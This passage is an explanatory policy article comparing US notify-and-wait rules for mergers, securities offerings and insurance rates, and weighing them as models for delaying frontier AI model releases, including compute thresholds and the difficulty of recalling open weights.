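# Premerger, securities and drug-trial waiting periods as models for delaying AI releases

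## What is a notify-and-wait rule, and how does it differ from a licence?

A notify-and-wait rule is a law that requires a party to tell an authority what it plans to do and then wait for a set time, called the waiting period. If the authority has not intervened by the end of that period, the party may go ahead. US law contains several such rules, including those for large mergers, the public sale of new securities and the first trials of a new drug in people. Under a licensing rule, by contrast, the party may not act until the authority gives its approval.

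Governments are now considering whether to delay the release of powerful AI models in the same way, because of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This executive order, issued in June, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days with certain models before developers release them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to impose mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a binding wait would need another legal basis.

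### Four ways to treat silence

Suppose a fictional developer, Northfield, has finished a model named Heron and is ready to publish it on 1 March. The government office that oversees AI does nothing. Whether Northfield may publish Heron then depends on the kind of rule in force.

| Rule | What Northfield must do | Earliest release if the office stays silent | Effect of the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
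| No duty | Nothing | 1 March | None |
| Notice only | Report by the day of release | 1 March | None |
| Notify-and-wait (30 days) | File on 1 March, then wait | 1 April | Works as a yes |
| Licence | Apply on 1 March, then wait for an answer | No date | Works as a no |

A notice-only rule gives the office information but no guaranteed time to use it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is an example. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or at the time it makes a new model available, so it can comply by releasing both at the same time.

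American insurance regulators have used all four kinds of rule side by side for insurers' prices. *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, sorts the states' rules by method. Under "no file", an insurer only keeps records. Under "use and file", it reports a new rate within some days of starting to charge it. Under "file and use", it reports beforehand, and many states add a wait of 15 to 90 days. Under "prior approval", it needs the insurance department's consent. The rule for a single product can also depend on market conditions. In Missouri, insurers may report workers' compensation rates up to 30 days after they start using them if the market is competitive, but must file 30 days ahead if it is not.

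The chart also shows why a rule's label is a poor guide to what it does. Many "prior approval" states have a deemer, a clause that treats a rate as approved if the department has not denied it within a fixed number of days. If the department does not respond, a prior-approval law with a 30-day deemer works as a notify-and-wait rule for the insurer. To classify any statute, a reader needs to check what happens if the deadline passes and the regulator has not acted.

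### Six parts of a notify-and-wait rule

Two rules with the same 30-day wait can differ greatly in how much delay they cause and how much power they give the authority. Six features account for most of the difference.

1. The trigger is the act, and usually the size of act, that brings the duty into play. Some states let insurers change rates freely within a band and require approval only outside it (the chart calls this flex rating). With AI the choice of act is awkward. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the most advanced models, points out that developers often use a model internally and test it with crowdworkers before any wide release, and that thieves may take it earlier still. A rule that begins at public release misses all of this.

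2. The filing is the set of documents, data or access that the party must hand over. A one-page form costs little and teaches the authority little. A demand for full test results may take longer to satisfy than the waiting period itself.

3. The start of the clock is normally the day on which the filing is complete, which may be later than the day on which it arrives. Whoever decides that a filing is complete therefore has some control over the calendar.

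4. Extension covers every way in which the end date can move. The authority may have a right to extra days, with or without a cap: New York's insurance department has 30 days for many rates and can stretch them to 45 at most. It may also be able to stop the clock, which means suspending or restarting the deadline, usually because information is missing. Movement in the other direction is early termination, where the authority ends the wait ahead of time. Michigan's insurance director, for instance, can shorten the 90-day wait for car insurance rates case by case.

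5. The default outcome is what the law provides if the authority does nothing by the deadline. In a notify-and-wait rule the party may act.

6. The last feature is who must go to court to stop the act. If the office has to persuade a judge to block Heron, it carries the cost and the burden of proof, and it will pick its cases. If it can issue a binding order by itself, Northfield has to sue to get the order lifted, and Heron stays unpublished in the meantime.

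Drafting choices under the third and fourth headings can matter more than the stated length of the wait. Suppose Northfield files on 1 March but leaves out a set of test results, the office objects on 20 March, and Northfield supplies the results on 25 March. If the law pauses the clock for those five days, the wait ends on 5 April. If the law restarts the clock, the wait ends on 24 April. An office that could restart the clock as often as it liked would have something close to a veto.

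### Frontier models and open-weight releases

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. That definition is too vague to serve as a legal trigger, so lawmakers usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which can be measured. New York's amended RAISE Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Laws can also select developers by their finances. The original New York law identified large developers by their spending on compute, while the amended law uses annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

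*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the options for defining the term. Compute is easy to verify, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better training methods let developers build strong models with less compute. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so a threshold at that level would already miss them. As an earlier example, the paper cites US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its processing speed. The government had to keep raising the figure as ordinary computers caught up, until the measure stopped being useful.

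Defining the frontier by capability avoids that problem but creates another, since nobody can test a model's abilities properly until it exists. This matters less for a rule about release than for a rule about training, because the model exists by the time it is ready for release. Choosing what to test is still hard. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this figure does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

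Developers release models in two main ways. In a hosted release, the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, study it and retrain it, including in ways that remove its safeguards.

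A developer can withdraw a hosted release. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks in 2026 and then returned with new guardrails. A developer that releases open weights can delete the files from its own page, but the copies on other people's disks keep working without any contact with the developer and can be copied without limit.

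Model weights are harder to recall than a dangerous drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts how an American company shipped Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, around the country in 1937. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find it. More than 100 people died, but the inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons, and each gallon they recovered could no longer harm anyone. Recovering 99 out of 100 copies of a model's weights achieves almost nothing, because anyone with the last copy can replace the others.

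### Why choose waiting over licensing?

The usual argument for a notify-and-wait rule is that, when most of the acts it covers are harmless, the authority can concentrate on the few that look bad, whereas a licence requires it to decide every case. The default outcome matters most in the cases that the authority never decides. In such a case, let p be the probability that the release is harmful, H the damage it would do if harmful, and B the loss to the public if a harmless release is withheld. The expected loss is p × H under a notify-and-wait rule, where silence permits the release, and (1 − p) × B under a licence, where silence blocks it. If one release in a hundred is harmful, the notify-and-wait rule has the better default as long as H is less than 99 times B.

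That condition probably holds for many business decisions, but it may well fail for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, even if such models are rare. The number of cases also matters. *Certified Safe* argues that few companies can afford to train dangerous models, so a regulator could examine each case. If that is right, the argument from workload is much weaker for frontier AI, unless the trigger is broad enough to cover hundreds of minor releases.

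Irreversibility, often given as another reason to choose a waiting period, mainly supports reviewing an act before it happens rather than after. Florida lets car insurers file their rates before or after using them, and an insurer that files afterwards must refund the excess premium if its rate turns out to be too high. Published model weights cannot be taken back, so notice on the day of release comes too late to prevent anything. However, irreversibility also raises H, which counts somewhat in favour of a licence over a waiting period. A legislator who chooses a waiting period for an irreversible act is relying on the authority to spot the bad cases in time.

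A better reason, at least for now, is that regulators don't know enough about AI to license it well. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. They argue that it is workable for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, can see that trials are taking place, and mostly knows what might go wrong, such as liver damage, which has established measurements. They find that frontier AI fits these conditions badly, because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes a register of advanced models as a lighter alternative, likewise holds that licensing suits mature industries and that safety tests for AI are not yet mature. A licensing authority has to decide what counts as safe enough, and without a good test for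 that, it will refuse or approve nearly everything.

Under a notify-and-wait rule, the authority needs only a reason to object, and each filing adds to what it knows. But an authority that cannot measure a danger will also struggle to find it in 30 days. Its ignorance is therefore an argument for the rule only if the filing includes something to learn from, such as test results or access to the model. The rule may also weaken the incentive to test. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the regulator's veto is a large part of why drug companies test so thoroughly, since its bar for launching a product is likely to be higher than the company's own. If a release can go ahead whenever the authority doesn't object, the developer has less reason to run extra experiments.

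Licences also impose costs on the companies that need them. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that licensing would shut out many new entrants and entrench the companies already in the market. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main expense of approval is the experiments that precede the decision. This suggests that a notify-and-wait rule with an equally demanding filing would save newcomers little money.

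### When waiting becomes permission

A long-standing worry about these rules is that the wait becomes, in practice, a requirement of consent. Suppose the office calls Northfield on day 28 to say that staff still have a few questions. Northfield may legally publish Heron when the period ends, but the office might sue, and it will also handle Northfield's next filing. Carpenter and Ezell describe this pressure among drug companies, which take care to stay on good terms with the FDA because their profits depend on products it has yet to authorise. The FDA has a formal veto, but an authority without one can still exert this pressure if it can delay the next filing.

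The result is de facto approval, because parties wait until the authority signals that it is content, even though the law requires no permission. Legislators can also openly replace a waiting period with an approval requirement, as they did with the 1938 drug law, which had given the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe product. In July 2026 the Cato Institute argued that the United States might already have an "FDA for AI" in practice. It cited OpenAI's delayed rollout of ChatGPT-5.6 after a reported White House request, and complained that nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release. This is weak evidence about waiting periods, since by Cato's own account export controls led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable. But the OpenAI case suggests that a company may delay a release at the government's request without any statutory deadline.

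De facto approval can leave a company worse off than a licensing rule would. A company that is refused a licence usually gets a written decision with reasons, which it can challenge in court, while a company that holds back after a phone call from the authority has no decision to challenge.

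## How does US merger review use a waiting period, and what has it done to mergers?

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but for six decades companies did not have to warn the government before merging. The two agencies that enforce the ban, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), often could not examine a deal until the companies had combined. They then had to sue to separate businesses that might already share staff, plants and customers. Supporters of a new law likened this to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Even after an agency had proved a completed merger unlawful, courts often would not undo it, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for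 Fiscal Year 2025*.

Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, now section 18a of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The Act kept the existing rules on which mergers are illegal and added a waiting period. The parties to large deals must notify both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days, so that the government can go to court while the companies are still separate. If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may complete, or "close," the deal.

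### Which deals the agencies see

Whether the parties to a merger must file depends mainly on the size of the deal. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Raises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026). The FTC adjusts the figure every year for growth in the economy. Above $535.5 million, the parties must file whatever their size, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees*. Between the two figures, they must file only if one side has annual sales or assets of roughly $100 million and the other has $10 million. Those amounts are in the Act's original dollars, and the yearly adjustments have since multiplied them by about 2.7.

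Some purchases are exempt whatever their value, including goods that a company buys in the ordinary course of business and holdings of up to 10% of a company's voting shares that the buyer acquires solely as an investment. FTC analysis suggests that only 15–20% of American deals are reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ban on anticompetitive mergers also covers the other deals, but nobody has to report them to the agencies.

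The buyer and seller normally each send a form to both the FTC and the DOJ, with data on the deal, their own businesses and the industry. The agencies generally may not publish these filings. The buyer also pays a fee, from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for those worth $5.869 billion or more, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026*. If a deal looks worth investigating, the two agencies agree which of them will do so.

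### The first thirty days

The waiting period begins when both agencies have received complete filings from both sides, and it ends 30 days later. For a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to the target's shareholders, the wait is 15 days. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next business day.

The Act limits the agencies' ability to delay a deal by calling a filing incomplete. A company that cannot finish the form may file what it has, with a statement of its reasons, and the waiting period still starts. In a tender offer, the waiting period starts when the buyer files, so the target of a hostile takeover can't hold up the deal by refusing to file.

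The agencies can also end the wait early. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, they granted 73–81% of requests for early termination. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it only in February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*. During those four years, harmless deals waited the full 30 days, although Congress had not changed the law on early termination. The agencies granted 265 of 911 requests (29%) in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, before the suspension ended.

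Sometimes the companies want a longer wait. If the staff still have questions in the fourth week, the buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which gives the agency another 30 days. The FTC wrote this practice into its rules because the extra time may avoid a far more expensive investigation. The buyer must refile within two business days, and can avoid a new fee only once and only if the deal has not materially changed, according to the FTC's *Withdraw and refile procedures tip sheet* (2025). Refiling is formally the buyer's choice, but a buyer that doesn't refile risks a demand that could take most of a year to satisfy.

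### The second request

That demand is called a second request. The agency handling the case may issue one at any time before the first period ends, requiring more information and documents from either company or both. To comply, a company may have to search many employees' files and hand over millions of documents and large volumes of data.

Once the agency has issued a second request, the companies may not close until 30 days after they comply with it, or, in a cash tender offer, 10 days after the buyer complies. Congress lengthened the wait for ordinary mergers from 20 days to 30 in amendments that the agencies put into effect in 2001, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The Act sets no deadline for complying, so the length of this stage depends on how much the agency asks for and how fast the companies can produce it.

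The Act requires "substantial" compliance but does not define it by a number or percentage. In practice, each company certifies that it has supplied what the agency asked for. A company that has not fully complied may instead submit what it has and explain the gaps. A company that thinks the demand is unduly burdensome, or that it has already done enough to comply, can petition a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case.

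If the agency thinks a company has not substantially complied with its request for information, it can ask a federal district court to extend the waiting period until the company does. Such disputes seldom reach a judge. In 2004 the FTC authorised its staff to sue the mining company Arch Coal over its certification of compliance, but Arch Coal withdrew the certification and supplied more information before the staff filed, according to *After Responding to the Second Request*. Under the Act, only a court can extend the wait beyond the 30 days that follow compliance, so the agency cannot restart the clock at will.

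The agencies get around this limit by asking the companies to agree to more time. In a timing agreement, the companies promise not to close until some date after the statutory period ends. The FTC's model agreement, published in 2018, uses a benchmark of 60 to 90 days after substantial compliance, with more time possible in complicated cases. The companies also promise to give 30 days' notice before they certify compliance and another 30 days' notice before they close.

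Companies sign partly because the agency may agree in return to search fewer employees' files, cover a shorter range of dates or take fewer depositions. Jones Day (2019) warned that if a company refuses, the agency might be less willing to narrow its demands or to finish by a particular date. The FTC cautioned in its announcement that companies that limit the staff's time may lose their chance to meet the senior officials and commissioners who decide the case. Companies probably also sign because an agency with only 30 days to read a huge production of documents may sue as a precaution, and a company that expects to persuade the staff would rather give them more time.

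Unlike the European Commission, the agency cannot block a merger by itself, even after the review. It has to sue in federal court and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps the companies separate while the case continues. If it does not sue, the companies may merge. The Act expressly allows the government to challenge the merger later, though it rarely does.

Timing agreements weaken this safeguard too. Under the FTC's model, the companies agree in advance to a restraining order that lasts until the fifth business day after the court rules on the injunction. The DOJ's version goes further, barring closing until 10 days after the court's final judgment, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review*. The government still carries the burden of proof at trial, but it no longer has to win an early order to stop the companies from closing in the meantime.

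### A merger from filing to closing

Suppose a company, Alder, agrees to buy its rival Birch for $800 million. The FTC takes the case, issues a second request and signs a timing agreement with the companies that sets a 60-day limit.

| Date in 2026 | Event | End of the statutory waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Alder and Birch file complete forms | 1 April |
| 31 March | Alder withdraws its filing because the FTC staff still have questions | None running |
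| 2 April | Alder refiles without a new fee | 4 May, because the thirtieth day is a Saturday |
| 4 May | The FTC issues a second request | 30 days after both companies substantially comply |
| 1 October | Both companies certify compliance | 2 November, because the thirtieth day is a Saturday |
| 2 November | The period ends and the FTC has not sued | Over, but the timing agreement still bars closing |
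| 30 November | The agreed 60 days end and the companies close | Over |

The deal takes 273 days. The two initial periods and the gap between them account for 63 days, the period after compliance for 32, and the timing agreement for another 28. Alder and Birch spend the remaining 150 days answering the second request. If the Act's 30-day wait were the only delay, the deal would close in early April.

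If the FTC had sued in November, the companies would have stayed separate until the court ruled on the injunction, and could have completed the merger soon after if they won. Many merger contracts set an "outside date" after which either side may end the agreement, so companies with a good case can still run out of time to argue it.

### Penalties for closing early

A party that closes too soon or fails to file faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. A year-long violation could cost about $19.4 million. The government has to go to court to recover the money.

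The ban also covers "gun jumping", in which the buyer takes control before the wait is over without formally closing the deal. The oil companies XCL, Verdun and EP Energy agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty after the government alleged that EP had let the other two run important parts of its daily business before Verdun completed its purchase. The penalty was 0.4% of the $1.4 billion purchase price.

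Misleading filings can bring larger penalties. In January 2025 the DOJ sued the investment firm KKR for allegedly altering and withholding documents, and in some cases not filing at all. The maximum penalty exceeds $650 million, but the case was still pending when the agencies published their report. The agencies are more lenient about honest mistakes. In fiscal 2025 they received 31 late "corrective" filings, and they generally seek no penalty from first-time offenders who forgot to file, provided they explain the error and correct it promptly.

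### How often the agencies intervene, and how long they take

Most deals go through without an investigation or a second request. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025, and the agencies were legally able to issue a second request in 1,944 of them. Of those, one of the agencies opened an initial investigation in 189 (9.7%), and they issued second requests in 41 (2.1%). The share receiving a second request has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% since 2016.

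Large deals are much more likely to receive second requests. Four of the 19 reported deals worth more than $10 billion received one, compared with four of the 286 worth $150–200 million. If bigger mergers tend to do more damage, this is the pattern one would hope for from a rule that lets officials choose their cases.

The agencies took enforcement action against 18 mergers during the year. Excluding two that had not been reportable or reported under the Act, that is roughly 0.8% of the 1,944 reported deals, though some of the actions concerned deals from earlier years. Fiscal 2024 was busier, with 59 second requests and 32 enforcement actions, according to *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026). Intervention can evidently vary a good deal from year to year under the same statute.

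The few deals that receive a second request face long delays. Investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 had taken an average of 9.1 months, according to Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's study of public disclosures. The average was regularly under eight months before 2015 and more than 12 months in 2025. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*, from another law firm, reports that the median significant investigation took 9.1 months in 2017 and 11.6 in 2025.

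Both firms' averages probably omit cases that ended quietly, because the agencies keep investigations confidential and the firms depend on what companies and officials disclose. Akin's figure for early 2026 seems to rest on only 16 investigations. It also appears to count from the announcement or signing of the deal, which would include the weeks that the companies spent preparing their forms. But even after a generous correction, the typical investigation would still be several times longer than the two 30-day periods in the Act.

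Data on cost are poorer. The usual figure is old and comes from a survey of merger lawyers that Boberg and Dick published in 2014. It put the median cost of complying with a second request at about $4.3 million, which would be a minor expense in a $10 billion merger but a serious one in a $150 million deal. The figure leaves out the harm that delay does to the business, such as when employees leave or customers put off signing contracts because they do not know who will own the company.

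The agencies have started to shorten the process. In July 2026 the Justice Department announced a return to targeted second requests, in which companies first hand over the material most likely to settle the matter. Under the new model agreement, officials offer a meeting within 21 days of that production, and within another 14 days they say whether they will close the case, narrow the request or insist on full compliance. The 35 days begin only once the companies finish the priority production, which has no deadline, and the DOJ alone decides what happens next. Morrison Foerster therefore advises companies to consider working towards full compliance at the same time, which would reduce the saving.

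### Is this approval in disguise?

Lawyers often speak as if the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act required approval for mergers. Morgan Lewis, explaining the 2026 thresholds, told clients that smaller deals "will not require a pre-closing filing and approval", although the Act does not require approval for larger deals either.

Sims and Herman (1997) argued in *The Effect of Twenty Years of Hart-Scott-Rodino on Merger Practice* that the Act had turned merger control from law enforcement, in which the government must persuade a judge, into something close to regulation by the agencies. An agency can delay a merger for months by issuing a broad second request for information, without having to prove anything. Because a merger loses value during the delay, the companies have reason to accept conditions that the agency might not have won in court, such as selling off part of the business. Since few cases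 reach a judge, the agencies increasingly decide what companies may do based on their own view of the law.

Recent figures fit this account fairly well. Of the 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, the agencies started contested litigation in only five. In the other 13, the companies abandoned the deal, restructured it or accepted an agreed order. Akin's figures for the first half of 2026 are similar. Of the 16 investigations, 14 ended with the companies free to merge, but seven of those involved a settlement. None of the 16 ended in a lawsuit to block the deal.

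However, a high settlement rate does not by itself show that delay forced the companies to settle. People often settle lawsuits because they expect to lose, and a company planning to buy its closest competitor may have a weak case. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how courts would have ruled on the mergers that never reached them. Sims and Herman's mechanism is plausible, but settlement counts can't measure how strong it is.

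Most deals clear review untouched. Almost 98% of the eligible transactions in fiscal 2025 received no second request, and about 90% did not even get an initial investigation. The FTC and DOJ did not have to decide that these mergers were good for competition, as a licensing authority would have. However, the figures omit deals that companies dropped before filing because their lawyers expected trouble. Some of that deterrence is what the law intends, and some may be excessive.

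Companies can also fight the FTC in court and win. The agency sued in March 2025 to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, and lost. It sued that August to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves, and won. The GTCR case also supports the critics a little, because the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business even though they won. The FTC counts that sale as a benefit to consumers, but someone who agreed with Sims and Herman would say that the agency got a concession the court had not found it was entitled to.

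The timing agreements are the best evidence that the statutory deadline still has force. By 2026 the DOJ's terms were so burdensome that many companies chose to comply in full without signing, which left the agency with only the 30 days in the Act. The DOJ responded by offering easier terms and cutting its standard no-closing period from 90 days to 60. A licensing authority would have no reason to bargain, because an applicant cannot go ahead without its answer.

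On balance, the term "de facto approval" fits the 2% of deals that get a second request much better than it fits the rest. Even in that 2%, a company can insist on going to court if it has the money and its contract allows enough time. Many lack the money or the time, and the agency knows this when it negotiates.

### What happens to deals below the line

Sims and Herman wrote about how the Act affects the mergers it covers. In February 2001 the basic size threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million, which made it possible to study what happens when the Act stops covering some mergers. Reported transactions fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, partly because of the new threshold and partly because the late-1990s merger boom had ended.

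*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change as a natural experiment. It compared mergers that the new threshold exempted with larger mergers that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. It also separated mergers between companies in the same industry from other mergers. This second comparison matters because antitrust officials mostly worry about deals between competitors. A recession or a stock market fall might reduce small deals of every kind, but there is no obvious reason it would increase small deals between competitors relative to the others.

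Wollmann found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers dropped almost to zero, while investigations of larger ones continued. Over the same period, the number of newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply relative to the comparison groups. The law on which mergers are illegal had not changed for exempt or larger mergers. This suggests that the duty to notify had been deterring some of these deals, and that companies went ahead with them once the agencies were unlikely to notice.

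The result does not show that the additional mergers were harmful. Two companies in the same industry code may not compete directly, and some mergers between small competitors make both more efficient. Filing also costs money, so a few harmless deals may have become worthwhile only once the companies no longer had to file. But these points don't easily explain why the agencies almost stopped investigating small mergers while keeping their full legal power over them. That drop suggests that the agencies depend heavily on being notified.

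A size threshold also gives companies a reason to structure deals to stay below it. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, another heart-valve developer, without filing, one day before agreeing to buy JenaValve. Edwards paid $115 million for JC Medical, just under the $119.5 million threshold at the time, and made a $25 million investment alongside the purchase, according to HaystackID's *July HSR Reported Transactions Climb to 233 as Fiscal 2026 Passes 2000* (2026). The FTC alleged that the parties had split the money to avoid review. In 2026, after Edwards had owned JC Medical for about two years, Edwards and the seller, Genesis MedTech, agreed to pay $12 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC called it the largest penalty ever for a failure to file.

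### The dispute over the 2025 form

How much the agencies learn in the first 30 days depends on the filing form, which had changed little in almost 50 years. In 2023 the FTC proposed a much longer form that it estimated would take an average of 144 hours to prepare, up from 37. After negotiations among its commissioners, the FTC adopted a shorter version in October 2024, with support from both parties' appointees. The estimate for that version was 105 hours, according to Mondaq's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC's 2025 HSR Filing Rules*. The Congressional Research Service's figure of 68 hours is the increase over the old form. As part of the compromise, the agencies agreed to resume early termination once the new form was in use.

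The form took effect on 10 February 2025. It collected information on companies' supply relationships, products in development, acquisitions over the previous five years and investors who could influence the merged company. The agencies wanted these details at the start because the old form might not reveal, for example, that a buyer was about to acquire its only future competitor. They argued that better information would let them drop harmless cases sooner and write narrower second requests for the others.

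Several business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Jeremy Kernodle, struck down the new form. The Act allows the FTC to require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger, and the judge read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The new form was estimated to cost an additional $139.3 million a year in executives' and lawyers' time, or about $70,000 per deal at the 2025 volume. The judge found the benefits unproven, as the FTC had not named one illegal merger in the old form's 46-year history that the new form would have caught. He also reasoned that because about 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation, every filer would be paying for an improvement that could help in at most 8% of cases.

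The demand for an example of a missed merger is hard to meet, because an agency often does not know what it has missed. But the FTC could perhaps have looked for one among the completed mergers that it later challenged. The argument about the 92% applies beyond mergers, since any rule that collects information from everyone to find a few bad cases will impose most of its costs on people who have done nothing wrong. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad cases would do, as well as on how rare they are. The judge also thought that the FTC should have considered cheaper alternatives, including voluntary submissions and more targeted second requests. Those would burden fewer companies, but officials would first have to identify the suspicious deals from the old form.

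Lengthening the initial wait could also help the agencies examine deals more closely. A bill introduced in Congress in 2022 would have extended it from 30 days to 120 for most deals, and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the new form, has also called for a longer period. Khan argued that Congress chose 30 days when the agencies received far fewer and simpler filings. A longer wait would also delay the harmless 98% unless the agencies often granted early termination, which they almost never did from 2021 to 2025.

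The FTC appealed the Texas ruling, but in March 2026 the appeals court refused to keep the new form in force while it considered the case. In May the court put the appeal on hold until the end of the year at the FTC's request (Wilson, Chung and colleagues, *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review*, 2026). The agencies had by then asked the public how to improve the form, and they told the court that they aimed to propose a new rule by the end of 2026 (Mondaq, *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation, Leaving Current Form in Place*, 2026). In the meantime the old form is back in use, although companies may still file the longer one.

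## Why do companies selling securities give up their twenty-day clock?

The Securities Act of 1933 sets a shorter wait than merger law. A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the offering, and it includes the prospectus that investors receive. Under section 8(a) of the Act, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, and the company may then sell even if the SEC has done nothing. But in normal times, nearly every company going public gives up this right on the cover page of its filing and waits for the SEC's staff to declare the statement effective.

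### What the statute provides

Weekends and holidays count towards the twenty days. If a company files before 5:30 p.m. on day 1, its registration statement takes effect at 5:30 p.m. on day 20, according to the law firm Davis Polk's memo *IPOs and other public offerings during the government shutdown* (2025). The SEC may choose an earlier date. Section 8, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 77h*, requires it to consider how much the public already knows about the company, how easily investors can understand the securities, and "the public interest and the protection of investors".

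An amendment normally restarts the count, because the Act treats the whole statement as filed on the day of the amendment. Suppose a company files on 4 March 2026, and its statement is due to take effect on 23 March. If it corrects a figure on 18 March, the new date is 6 April. The company keeps the original date only if the SEC consented to the amendment or ordered it.

The SEC examines whether the company has told investors what they need to know. It does not decide whether the securities are a good investment, so a company may sell shares in a business that will probably fail if the prospectus makes the danger clear. Prospectuses therefore carry a warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities.

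The SEC can issue two kinds of formal order against a defective statement. If the statement is incomplete or inaccurate on its face, the SEC can issue a refusal order, which keeps it from taking effect. It has to notify the company within ten days of the filing and offer a hearing. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omission, the SEC can issue a stop order, which suspends it even after sales have begun. The SEC must give notice and offer a hearing within 15 days, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes. While either order stands, the company may not even offer the securities. The SEC issues these orders itself, whereas the merger agencies have to persuade a judge.

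### How a filing moves in practice

SEC Rule 473 lets a company switch off the twenty-day clock with a paragraph called a delaying amendment. Amendments restart the count, and under the wording in LegalFix's *Delaying amendments*, the law treats the paragraph as an amendment that the company files again whenever a new filing date is needed to keep the statement from taking effect. The twenty days therefore do not run out while the delay is in place. The delay ends when the SEC sets an effective date or when the company files a further amendment that starts a new twenty-day count.

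The staff then decide whether to give the filing a full review, a targeted review or none (DLA Piper, *SEC publishes filing guidance following end of government shutdown*, 2025). If they review it, they send a comment letter with questions and requests for changes. The company replies and amends the document, and the staff may send further letters until they have no more comments.

At that point the company and its underwriters, the investment banks that sell the securities, ask for acceleration under Rule 461. They name the day, and sometimes the hour, when they want the statement to take effect. The staff usually agree. The rule states a general policy of granting such requests as soon as possible (eCFR, *Acceleration of effective date*).

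It also lists grounds for refusal, some of which have little to do with the quality of the prospectus. The SEC may refuse if it is investigating the company or one of its underwriters, if an underwriter lacks enough capital, or if the securities industry's self-regulatory body has not cleared the underwriters' pay. None of these facts would by itself justify a stop order against an accurate registration statement. The SEC can act on them because companies ask it for a favour that the Act does not require them to seek.

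### Why both sides prefer to wait

The most practical reason is the share price. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, the bankers collect orders for several days and then set the price. The registration statement must include that price when it takes effect, unless Rule 430A applies. That rule lets companies add the price afterwards, but on its face it covers only statements that the staff have "declared" effective. A company relying on the statutory clock would therefore have to set its price almost three weeks ahead, and changing the price would restart the clock.

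This problem barely affects some issuers. A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), for example, raises money to buy a business it has not yet chosen. Its value is the cash it raises, so it can set the price in advance without putting investors off (Carrier Management, 2025). For an ordinary company, the wording of the SEC's pricing rule makes the twenty-day route much less useful than it appears from the Act.

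Acceleration also lets a company choose the day its registration takes effect, which would otherwise depend on when it filed. If share prices fall sharply in the week of the planned sale, the company can wait for them to recover before asking the staff to act.

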